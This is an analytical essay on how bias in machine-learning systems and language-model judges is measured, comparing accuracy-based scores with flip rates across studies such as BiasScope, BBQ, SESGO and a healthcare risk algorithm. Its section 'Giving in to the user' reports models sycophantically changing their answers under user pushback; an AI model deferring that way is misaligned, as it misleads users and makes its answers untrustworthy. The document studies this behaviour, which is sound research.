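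Another objection is that removing bias should not be a goal in itself. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) argues that what matters is which values affect a system's results and whether the system's aim is worth pursuing, not neutrality for its own sake. Ghosh and Wilson give the example of a model that offers flu shots to older adults before younger ones. It treats people differently by age, but this bias should not be removed, because older people are at higher risk.

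Even for critics, removing bias is probably a means to something else, such as fairness or respect, so their complaint makes more sense as an objection to making accuracy the end. If a stereotype insults people, a developer has a reason to remove it for as long as it does, but a developer who removes it because it lowers the score may lose that reason with the next version of the test.

### Whose errors count

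*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) criticizes statistical definitions of fairness in general for not specifying whose errors matter or how the harm grows with the number of mistakes. Somebody has to decide, and a tester who uses an ordinary accuracy score has decided that every mistake matters equally.

Experiments on photo search suggest that this is often false. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied errors in which a system reports an object that is not in the picture. They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects are stereotypically associated with men or women. Of the 23 people asked about ovens, 12 associated them with women, while none of the 18 asked about bowls did. If a search for ovens and a search for bowls each wrongly return a photo of a woman, an accuracy score counts the two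 errors equally.

Wang and colleagues then showed other participants search results with different kinds of errors. Errors that reinforced a stereotype felt worse to participants than errors that didn't, and the effect was stronger among women. They found little immediate change in participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The study is therefore evidence that brief exposure to these errors hurts people's feelings, which is a harm, but not that it affects how people treat women.

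One reply is that a tester can give errors different weights. Doctors might count one missed cancer as heavily as ten false alarms, and a photo company could count the oven error twice. This keeps the answer key but loses some of its main advantage, since people who agree on what is in a photo may disagree about the weights. Weighting also doesn't help with a biased answer that the test marks as correct, because there is no error to weight.

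The experiments also pose a problem for critics who would rather rely on their own sense of what is harmful. Earlier researchers had treated a model's mistaken detection of keyboards in photos of men as a stereotype. But when Wang and colleagues asked 15 people about keyboards, none associated them with either sex. Just 13 of the 80 objects were seen as gender-stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them.

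Asking the public also has problems. When a system wrongly reported items such as cosmetics, men tended to find the error more harmful in photos of men than in photos of women. Wang and colleagues suggest the error may have threatened the men's sense of masculinity. If developers prioritized the errors that upset people most, they would be enforcing the norm that men don't wear make-up. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm cannot be the only guide to which errors to fix.

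### Groups too small to move the score

Small groups have little influence on an overall score. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes accuracy on a full sample as a weighted average, dominated by the largest groups:

overall accuracy = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the test × accuracy for the group)

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time for everyone, and a new version is right only 50% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of the test. Overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points (0.02 × 40). Raising accuracy by one point for the other 98% would add 0.98 points. If it could make only one of these changes, a team that cared only about overall accuracy would choose the small improvement for the majority over a complete repair for the minority. This is the ethical claim in practice, because the team has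 some reason to help the small group but a stronger reason to help the majority.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a medical example in which high overall accuracy can hide that a model consistently misses a rare but aggressive cancer. It adds that standard industry leaderboards rarely report results by subgroup.

The obvious remedy is to report accuracy for each group separately, which is what a group gap requires. The objection is therefore to averaging, not to accuracy as such. But separate scores need enough people in each group. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each group needs:

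n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² ÷ δ²

δ is the gap in error rates that the tester hopes to detect, σ is how much error rates vary from speaker to speaker, and the two z values depend on how sure the tester wants to be. For a gap of 10 percentage points, a σ of 15 points and the usual levels of certainty, Herron and colleagues arrive at about 35 speakers per group. That is right for a test that looks for a gap in either direction, but they describe a one-directional test, for which the formula gives about 28. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so a gap of 5 points would take about 140 speakers per group. Collecting more recordings from the same people helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the differences between speakers.

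Testers sometimes respond by merging small groups into a category called "other". Herron and colleagues accept that this can be necessary, but warn that it hides the merged groups. Broad categories can also mislead. In one dataset they discuss, the error rate for men was twice that for women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American. To separate the effect of sex from that of race, a tester would have to compare African American men with African American women, and each split like this makes the groups smaller.

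Small samples can also make a gap look larger than it is. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that random variation inflates common measures of group differences. For example, if a system is right 90% of the time for each of two groups, but is tested on only 30 cases per group, the measured scores will differ by about 6 points on average. Developers who treat this difference as real might give up accuracy to close a gap that does not exist. Metrics that don't need ground truth, such as flip rate, would also be unreliable with so few cases.

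### Equality by making things worse

A group gap is the difference between two scores, so developers can close it by lowering the better one. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose a cancer screening system catches 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. If the rate in the first group falls to 70%, the gap is zero, but 20 more of every 100 patients with cancer in that group go undiagnosed, and nobody in the second group is better off.

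Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this happens with many existing methods. They write that most researchers define fairness as reducing gaps between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible. The accuracy condition is part of the problem. Suppose that catching 20 more cancers in the worse-served group would mean 60 more false alarms, a net increase of 40 errors. Missing 20 more cancers in the better-served group would add at most 20 errors. A program that looks for the most accurate way to equalise the groups' detection rates will choose to miss more cancers, although doctors would probably prefer to catch more and accept the false alarms.

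Outside medicine, a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice covers housing ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed that the people who see such an ad should roughly match, by sex and estimated race, the people eligible to see it. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If eligible users are half men and half women, but men get 40% of the showings, the result is 0.1, meaning 10% of the showings would have to move from women to men for the shares to match.

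In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta can also comply by showing the ad less often to the group that sees it more. They ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction reduced the mismatch, but the corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money. They also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did.

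The settlement concerns who sees an ad, not accuracy, so levelling down is a risk for equality measures in general. Flip rates have a similar weakness. A model that rejects every résumé has a flip rate of zero, because changing the name never changes its answer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that a measure of equality is a helpful warning when people use it only for diagnosis. The harm comes from making a smaller gap the goal. Levelling down is therefore a strong objection to some ways of removing bias, but a weak objection to measuring bias as a difference in accuracy.

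The levelling-down objection also fits poorly with the charge that performance-based metrics reduce bias detection to a means. A developer who cared only about performance would never lower one group's score to match another's, because that makes performance worse. The people tempted to level down are those who value equality for its own sake or have to satisfy a regulator. The two objections apply to different people, and a critic who makes both should say which applies to whom.

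Many people regard equal service as a goal in itself. Herron and colleagues call it increasingly imperative that speech recognition work equally well for all speakers, and they count a system as fair if the performance gap is statistically negligible. For people who hold this view, the gap directly measures what they care about, so they are not using the metric as a means to a higher overall score. They can also avoid levelling down, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests doing so by combining the equality requirement with a baseline for each group, so that no group ends up worse off than it would be without the requirement.

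With the data they have, developers may be able to close some gaps between groups' scores only by making one group's score worse. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally do better for some than for others, because the groups' data differ. For example, an illness may be harder to predict in one population from the information that doctors record. Developers could still collect better data, and a gap may be a good reason to do so.

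Another option is to require a minimum standard rather than equality. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a software toolkit that lets developers require, for instance, that a system for classifying skin conditions catch at least 70% of cases in every group. Developers can also forbid changes that reduce the number of people the system selects in a group. Selecting more people can't reduce the number of true cases caught, so this prevents levelling down on that measure. The drawback is more false alarms, and somebody still has to decide how many are acceptable for each case caught.

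## Whether bias can change answers and leave accuracy the same

The detection claim depends on its second step, that some biases do not worsen any score. Simple arithmetic shows that this is possible, and it does happen in tests of language models.

### How changed answers cancel out

Suppose a tester asks a model N questions that each have one right answer, changes a feature that should not matter, and asks them again. Some answers go from right to wrong (call their number a), some from wrong to right (b), and some from one wrong answer to another (c). The model loses a right answers and gains b, so:

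accuracy drop = (a − b) ÷ N

flip rate = (a + b + c) ÷ N

The flip rate exceeds the drop by (2b + c) ÷ N, which can't be negative, so the drop is never larger than the flip rate. The drop is zero whenever a equals b. For example, if 60 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong, 60 go from wrong to right and 30 go from one wrong answer to another, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 15%.

High accuracy limits how many changes can cancel out in this way. If each question has only one right answer, an answer that changes must be wrong before or after the change, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. A model that is right 95% of the time in both runs can change at most 10% of its answers, compared with 60% for a model that is right 70% of the time. The limit does not apply where several answers are acceptable, as with the "ece" request to ChatGPT.

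In practice, newly right and newly wrong answers sometimes cancel exactly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares language models with versions compressed to make them cheaper to run. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those 145, more than 7% of answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme comparison, on 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right. An exact tie is more likely to occur by chance on a test this small.

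Compression is not a social bias, however, and most disturbances can be expected to lower accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that a random change to the answer on a four-option question always spoils a right answer but fixes a wrong one only a third of the time. If a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 10% of its answers change at random, about 70 go from right to wrong and only 10 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 6 points. A bias that only changes answers at random will usually lower accuracy.

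When a bias pushes answers in one direction, its effects on accuracy cancel out more easily, because on some questions it pushes toward the right answer. In one story from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), for example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class. One finds the class too easy and the other is afraid of failing, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The early language models tested in the paper were on average up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype than when it conflicted with one. For gender, the difference was over 5 points in most models.

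Suppose a stereotype raises accuracy by 1.7 points on questions whose right answer fits it and lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on an equal number whose right answer doesn't. Overall accuracy stays the same, and the 3.4-point gap appears only when the tester scores the two groups separately. If the test had more questions of the first kind, the bias would raise overall accuracy.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

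Accuracy can also be equal for two groups when the mistakes help one and hurt the other. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay a loan. In the first group, the model wrongly refuses 100 people who would repay. In the second, it wrongly approves 100 who would not. It makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 90% for both groups, but it approves 400 people in the first group and 600 in the second.

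A tester who compared only wrongful refusals would find the difference, since the model refuses 20% of the good borrowers in one group and none in the other. The wrongful refusal rate is also a performance measure that needs an answer key, so the example shows a weakness of overall accuracy but not of all such measures.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) describes an experiment in which changing a judge model's prompt shifted its verdicts but left its accuracy nearly the same. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. The answers stayed fixed, and only the four worked examples in the prompt changed. With two accepted and two rejected examples, the judge wrongly accepted 33 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 36, for a total of 69 errors. With three accepted examples and one rejected, it wrongly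 accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7, for a total of 73.

When the examples in the prompt were skewed instead of balanced, the judge's accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 63.5%, but the share of answers it accepted rose from 55% to 86%. Human annotators accepted 56.5%. Another balanced set of examples led to 82 errors, compared with 73 for the skewed set, so a tester choosing between those two prompts by accuracy would have picked the skewed one. If a school graded one class with the first balanced prompt and another with the skewed one, the grading could be nearly as accurate for both classes while their pass rates were very different.

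Only one set in the experiment was skewed toward acceptance, and it also had a different mix of question types. A set skewed toward rejection did not make the judge stricter, so the effect may depend on the judge already leaning toward "yes".

### The rule in BiasScope

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, define bias in a judge model as a systematic tendency that can make its verdicts depart from "objective and equitable standards". Their program for finding such biases, however, counts a bias only if it makes the judge less accurate. It starts with a judge, a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. It then works as follows:

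1. A larger model, the teacher, rewrites each worse answer to include a feature from the list, such as extra length, and tries not to make the answer correct.
2. The judge picks the better answer in each pair and explains its choice.
3. The program keeps only the pairs that the judge got wrong, and asks the judge to explain its mistaken reasoning further.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they seem to reveal, merges duplicates and removes any that are already on the list.
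5. To validate a new candidate, the teacher takes 620 pairs from JudgeBench, a test in which one answer of each pair is objectively correct, and plants the feature in every wrong answer.
6. If the judge's error rate is higher than on the original pairs, the candidate joins the list. The program runs for up to four rounds.

A judge that chooses between two answers can't switch from one wrong verdict to another, so c is zero, and the rule in step 6 requires only that a be greater than b. A candidate would therefore fail if it turned 60 right verdicts wrong and 60 wrong verdicts right, but pass if it turned one right verdict wrong and changed nothing else. Step 3 also excludes biases that don't reduce accuracy, because the teacher never reads an explanation of a correct verdict.

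It makes sense to plant the feature in the wrong answer. If the judge favors long answers, padding the wrong one pushes the judge toward a mistake that nobody can dismiss as a matter of taste. If the teacher padded the right answer instead, the same bias would make the judge more accurate, and the rule would reject the candidate. A bias against long answers would have the opposite effects.

| Judge's attitude to the feature | Feature in the wrong answer (BiasScope) | Feature in the right answer |
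|---|---|---|
| Likes it | More errors, so the bias counts | Fewer errors |
| Dislikes it | Fewer errors, so the bias does not count | More errors |

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it matters which answer is changed. The paper measures the share of verdicts that stay the same after a change, which is 1 minus the flip rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 97% of its verdicts when the worse answer was given a sad tone, but only 26% when the better answer was. It repeated 99.9% of its verdicts when nothing changed, so random variation explains almost none of the difference.

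Claude 3.5 Sonnet was evidently biased against sad answers, and BiasScope would probably have missed this. Its teacher would add sadness only to wrong answers, which the judge should reject anyway, so the bias would not cause errors. Describing the bias as a preference for neutral prose would not help much, since most wrong answers are presumably neutral already. And if two answers are equally good, a judge can favor either without making an error, whichever one has the feature.

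The rule also accepts very small effects. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as the judge, it accepted "stereotype bias" as a bias when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.5%, and another candidate when the rate rose to 37.1%. The smaller rise is two or three verdicts out of 620. The same judge's error rate on the original pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round.

These limits matter less to a developer who only wants a more accurate judge. When Lai and colleagues trained two judges on pairs with planted features, the judges' error rates on another test fell from 14.3% to 13.3% and from 21.5% to 20.3%. Training on the same data without planted features raised both error rates.

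### More biases or bigger ones

BiasScope found 48 biases in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are more stable and less affected by biases.

Their own figures can also be read differently. They found the fewest biases in the largest model, but each raised its error rate by 10.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for the middle model and 4.5 for the smallest. The largest model also had more accuracy to lose, since it started with 62.3% of its verdicts right and the smallest with 51.4%. But even as a share of the verdicts each model initially got right, the average loss was larger for the largest model, at about 16% compared with 9% for the smallest.

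The longer list for the smallest model may partly reflect how the program works. A weak judge makes more mistakes, which gives the teacher more explanations to draw candidates from. When Lai and colleagues used all of a dataset's pairs for Mistral 7B instead of a quarter of them, the number of biases from one round rose from 12 to 27. A judge that is close to guessing may also pass the validation step by luck, because small random changes raise its error rate about as often as they lower it.

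Many of the biases also overlap. The lists include preferences for length, elaboration, completeness and complexity, which may all reflect a preference for longer answers. Lai and colleagues checked this on a general test by cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length. The error rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which had risen from 24.9% to 46.4%, fell to 27.9%. They take the remaining 3-point increase as evidence that length is not the main cause, but shortening the answers removed most of the increase. Cutting an answer short may also make it easier to reject, so the test does not show how much of the effect was due to length.

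Planted features slightly lowered the error rate in two cases, from 54.5% to 54.1% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model on code and from 47.7% to 47.3% for Mistral 7B on reasoning. Guessing would give 50%. Lai and colleagues suggest that when a task is too hard for a judge, its verdicts are nearly random, which masks the bias.

This may be true of these two judges, but not in general. Llama 3.1 8B was also close to guessing on code, with an error rate of 52.4%, and planted features raised it by 9.1 points. A judge that couldn't tell right from wrong code but strongly favored long answers would choose the padded wrong answer almost every time. The small falls could therefore also mean that the features didn't make these judges more likely to choose an answer on those tasks, or made them more likely to choose it on some questions and less likely on others.

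### Social biases in judge models

In another experiment by Lai and colleagues, the starting list contained five social biases, about gender stereotypes, racial stereotypes, pronouns, culture and names. After one round with three judges, the new biases were mostly preferences for qualities such as length and complexity. They cautiously infer that the judges are "largely unaffected by social biases".

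The experiment gives little support to this conclusion. Step 4 removes any bias already on the list, so the program could not have reported the five social biases as new discoveries. JudgeBench's questions cover general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, where an answer's author or subject seldom has an obvious sex or race. The program also tends to miss dislikes, including prejudice against a group.

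Identity statements did affect one of the three judges, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in another test. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a statement about the identity of the answer's author, such as "I am a woman", at the start of the better answer and left the worse one unchanged. Of the judge's originally correct verdicts, 22.0% became wrong when the statement was about gender and 28.8% when it was about race. Bias may not explain all of these changes. A remark about the author's race is irrelevant in an answer about arithmetic, so a judge could reasonably mark the answer down for including it, and some verdicts might have changed even without the statement.

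Zhou and colleagues count only changes from right to wrong:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that go from right to wrong ÷ verdicts that were right at first

They do this to separate bias from ignorance. A judge may prefer a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, and they object that the measure in *Justice or Prejudice?*, which ignores correctness, doesn't distinguish the two. This is fair, since a judge that always gives the same wrong verdict would get a perfect score for stability. But their own measure misses favoritism. If a judge prefers answers by women, adding "I am a woman" to the better answer makes the judge more accurate, and the measure records no bias.

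Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing changed verdicts with a baseline, which does not require knowing which answer was better. They told judges that one answer was written by, for instance, a gay person, a Muslim or a refugee. ChatGPT changed 32.1% of its verdicts, compared with 9.4% when they repeated the question unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 8.6%, but it also changed 8.5% on an unchanged repeat, so there is no sign that the writer's stated identity affected its verdicts overall.

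Zhou and colleagues also provide real values of a and b. They tested 18 judges on up to twelve kinds of planted features, including length, confident tone, fake citations, gender and race, and published the number of changes in each direction. The last two columns of the table follow from those numbers.

| Judge | Right to wrong (a) | Wrong to right (b) | Verdicts (N) | Accuracy drop | Flip rate |
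|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 4,504 | 21.5 points | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 437 | 340 | 4,504 | 2.2 points | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 4,504 | 2.1 points | 15.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama version) | 288 | 243 | 3,004 | 1.5 points | 17.7% |

The accuracy drop works well for GPT-3.5 Turbo because nearly all its changed verdicts got worse. For Skywork-Reward-V2, the drop is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056), although more than one verdict in six changed. Someone who looked only at the drop could conclude that the planted features made no difference.

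Not all of those changes are bias. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite both answers in many pairs, and a rewrite can unintentionally make an answer slightly better or worse. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, because this judge gives each answer a numerical score instead of writing out a verdict. The better answer's average lead fell from 9.15 to 8.54 after the answers were changed, so the features also had some effect on the scores behind the verdicts.

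### Bias scores that depend on accuracy

Some tests measure the direction of errors as well as their number. BBQ does this with ambiguous questions. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. Nothing in the story indicates who it was, so the correct answer is "unknown" and naming either person is an error. Answers based on a stereotype therefore lower the model's accuracy score.

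BBQ also has a bias score. As *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the score starts from the number of answers that reflect the stereotype, divided by the number of answers other than "unknown". BBQ rescales this share to run from −1 to 1 and, for ambiguous questions, multiplies it by the error rate:

direction = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

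bias score = (1 − accuracy) × direction

Suppose one model answers "unknown" to 500 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, gives a stereotyped answer to 400 and goes against the stereotype on the other 100. Its direction is 0.6 and its bias score is 0.30. A second model answers "unknown" to 950 and gives a stereotyped answer to the other 50. Its direction is 1, the maximum, because it follows the stereotype every time it names somebody, but its bias score is only 0.05. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), which puts the score on a scale from −100 to 100, describes values near zero as low bias or neutral.

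Multiplying by the error rate gives a score equal to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of answers against the stereotype, divided by the total number of questions. This is a sensible measure of how often users meet a stereotype on balance, and by that standard the second model is better, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a model leans when it gives an answer other than "unknown". A model that always answers "unknown" scores zero, whatever it would answer if it had to name someone.

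Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *SESGO*, adapted the BBQ method to Latin America, with 4,156 Spanish prompts, many of them based on local sayings about race, class, women and migrants. They argue that accuracy alone is not enough because two models with similar accuracy can differ in whom their errors harm. Their score combines both:

size of bias score = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (share of errors against the marginalized group − share of errors against the other group)²]

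Both shares are fractions of all answers, so they can't add up to more than the error rate. A plus or minus sign shows which group the errors hurt more.

If two models are both right 80% of the time, one whose errors all harm the marginalized group scores √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and one whose errors are evenly split scores 0.20. The score distinguishes the two models, as Robles and colleagues intended, but the second model gets a substantial bias score for errors that favor neither group.

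The size of the score always lies between the error rate and about 1.41 times the error rate. A model that is right 95% of the time but harms the marginalized group with every mistake scores about 0.07, so it looks less biased than a model that is right 90% of the time with evenly split mistakes, which scores 0.10. On ambiguous questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.694 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.196, and most of that difference must come from how often each model was wrong.

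### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user instead of relying on its own reasoning, can change answers for the better as well as for the worse. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged the answers that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave in to the challenge in 58.19% of cases, moving to a right answer in 43.52% of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.66%.

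On these figures, giving in to pressure raised accuracy by about 29 points, which was possible only because many of the original answers were wrong. A metric that counts only losses of accuracy would detect no bias here, even though the models changed more than half of their answers.

Researchers disagree on whether changes from wrong to right should count as bias. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but scores only changes from right to wrong, since the reverse is "not clearly an error". *BASIL* (2025) points out that a change of mind can be rational if the objection contains real evidence. But it also criticizes accuracy as a measure, because accuracy captures only the harmful changes and requires ground truth, which many subjective questions lack.

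A patient who asks about a medicine mainly needs the final answer to be right. A tester who wants to know whether a model keeps its answers under pressure should care about changes toward right answers as well as wrong ones, because a model that changes its answer whenever someone objects is unreliable even when the objections are right. Fanous and colleagues found that simple objections led to the most changes toward right answers, while objections with citations led to the most changes toward wrong ones. A simple objection offers little evidence, so deference probably explains some of the improvements, although an objection may also prompt a model to check its work.

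### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A stereotype could also shape a model's reasoning and still lead to the right answer. In the BBQ story where the girl is afraid of failing maths, a model that answers "the girl" by relying on the stereotype that girls are bad at maths gets full marks. BBQ guards against this with versions in which the two children swap roles, so a model that ignored the story would get some of them wrong. But a model could use the story to answer every question correctly and still add a stereotyped remark about girls to its explanation, which would not lower its score.

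BBQ and SESGO score only the final choice, so neither would record the remark. BiasScope's teacher reads explanations, but only those for wrong verdicts. None of the three therefore measures how common such reasoning is. Reading every explanation would help but would still miss some bias, because Ye and colleagues found that judges scored an answer differently when they were told it was a revised version, without ever mentioning the revision as a reason.

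The nearest evidence concerns probabilities rather than explanations. An older test, UnQover, compares the probabilities a model assigns to two people as answers to a question that the text leaves open. Parrish and colleagues accept that it probably detects biases that BBQ misses, because bias can shift these probabilities without changing the model's answer. But they argue that nobody can link such biases to harm, since the model's behaviour stays the same. This is convincing for a model that always gives its most probable answer. Many chatbots, however, choose partly at random, so making a stereotyped answer more probable also makes it appear more often.

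### Accuracy and stability across judges

The best evidence that less accurate judges are also more biased comes from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) gave eight judge models 419 pairs of answers, then swapped the order of the answers in each pair. The correlation between a judge's accuracy and the share of its verdicts that changed was −0.957, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The least accurate judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time and changed 32.0% of its verdicts. Four versions of MiniMax, all much more accurate, changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of theirs.

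If this pattern held everywhere, testers could use accuracy as a rough guide to position bias, and improving accuracy would usually reduce the bias too. But part of the relationship is arithmetic. A judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a judge that changes 32% of its verdicts must be wrong at least 16% of the time, averaged over both orders.

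Yang and colleagues describe the result as an association on one dataset and one panel of models, not as a mechanism. Their eight judges come from only two model families. Zhou and colleagues tested all 18 of their judges by planting features other than position in the answers, and also tested 11 of them for position bias. Across the 18, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate is about −0.55. Two of the judges, Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen version) and one based on Tulu 3, were equally accurate on the original pairs, at 80.3%. The planted features changed 15.6% of the Skywork judge's verdicts and 28.0% of the Tulu judge's.

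Even if accuracy correlated perfectly with the flip rate across judges, it could not replace the flip rate, because it would only rank the judges and the best of them could still be biased. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of the MiniMax versions, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. The correlation also compares different judges, so it does not show what happens when someone alters a single judge's prompt. By altering one judge's prompt, Ahmad and colleagues raised its acceptance rate by 31 points, while its accuracy changed by 2 points.

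## What happens when bias makes a system more accurate

A bias raises a system's accuracy when it tends to push the system toward the answers a test treats as correct. This can happen when most of the questions fit a stereotype, when the labels reflect other people's prejudice, or when the stereotype is a fairly good guide to the facts. A developer who chooses between systems by accuracy will then tend to choose the more biased one. If a task has no right answers, accuracy can't guide the choice.

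### Tests that fit the stereotype

Suppose a test has 100 questions about people in short stories, and in 90 of them the right answer fits a gender stereotype. One model ignores the stories and always follows the stereotype, so it gets 90% right. Another reads the stories and gets 80% right, both when the answer fits the stereotype and when it doesn't, so it scores 10 points lower. If only 50 of the 100 answers fit the stereotype, the first model's score drops to 50%, 30 points below the second's.

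Overall accuracy is again a weighted average, so it depends on the share of questions whose right answer fits the stereotype. The stereotyping model is right on all of those questions and wrong on all the ones whose right answer contradicts the stereotype, so its accuracy equals that share. It beats the other model whenever the share is above 80%.

A model's accuracy on each kind of question doesn't depend on the share, so neither does the difference between them:

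stereotype gap = accuracy on questions that fit − accuracy on questions that contradict

| Model | Accuracy if 90 of 100 fit | Accuracy if 50 of 100 fit | Stereotype gap in either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the stereotype | 90% | 50% | 100 points |
| Reads the story | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

A carefully built test can still be lopsided. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used US labour statistics in which women made up 95% of secretaries and 2% of carpenters. If a tester collected true sentences about American secretaries at random, a model that assumed every secretary was a woman would be right about 95% of the time.

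Zhao and colleagues built a test called WinoBias to expose such models. It tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives an example: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician, and still does if "he" becomes "she", but the sentence then contradicts the stereotype that physicians are men. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences covering 40 occupations, and half of the sentences fit gender stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues count a system as biased if it does better on that half.

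All three systems tested, one based on rules, one on hand-designed features and one on a neural network, did better on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that contradicted it, by an average of 21.1 points in F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds. The rule-based system had the largest gap. When the grammar gave no clue, it scored 76.7 on sentences that fit the stereotype and 37.5 on those that contradicted it.

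Zhao and colleagues then retrained the neural system on extra text with the genders swapped, replaced names with placeholders and used word representations with less gender bias. On the sentences without grammatical clues, its score fell from 76.0 to 63.9 where the sentence fitted the stereotype and rose from 49.4 to 62.8 where it didn't. The average barely changed, from 62.7 to 63.4. But if 90% of the sentences had fitted the stereotype, the average would have fallen from about 73 to 64, and a developer who looked only at the average would have kept the biased system.

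Comparing accuracy between groups could also miss this bias. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023), which applies WinoBias to language models, reports both the stereotype gap and the difference in accuracy between sentences with male and female pronouns. In a balanced test, a model that always follows the stereotype gets half of the "he" sentences and half of the "she" sentences right, so the difference between the pronouns is zero although the stereotype gap is 100 points.

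The stereotype gap is itself a difference in performance, so WinoBias shows that performance-based metrics can detect bias when somebody knows which stereotype to look for. It can't show that a system is unbiased, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A system that guessed at random would have a gap near zero, and so might one that is biased about occupations WinoBias doesn't test.

Zhao and colleagues also found less bias in ordinary text. When they swapped the genders in a standard collection of documents, the neural system lost 0.5 points and the feature-based system lost 1.0. They conclude that systems often ignore gender when other clues are strong enough. This is somewhat reassuring, although many answers can change with only a small drop in accuracy if the changes cancel out.

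### Labels that contain the bias

Balancing a test's questions doesn't help if the answers it counts as correct are wrong. In the best-known case, from American healthcare, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for programs with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year in the United States.

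The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its program if their risk score was in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help them. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm that produced the scores predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, without using race.

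Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The scores looked sound when measured against costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. So the algorithm underestimated Black patients' costs relative to white patients' by 3% to 4%, which few people would have called a serious bias.

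The scores were badly biased when measured against health. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of about 26%. This happened because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of this spending gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of the gap, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

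To find out how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not achieve this, because the simulation used records of how ill patients turned out to be in the year being predicted.

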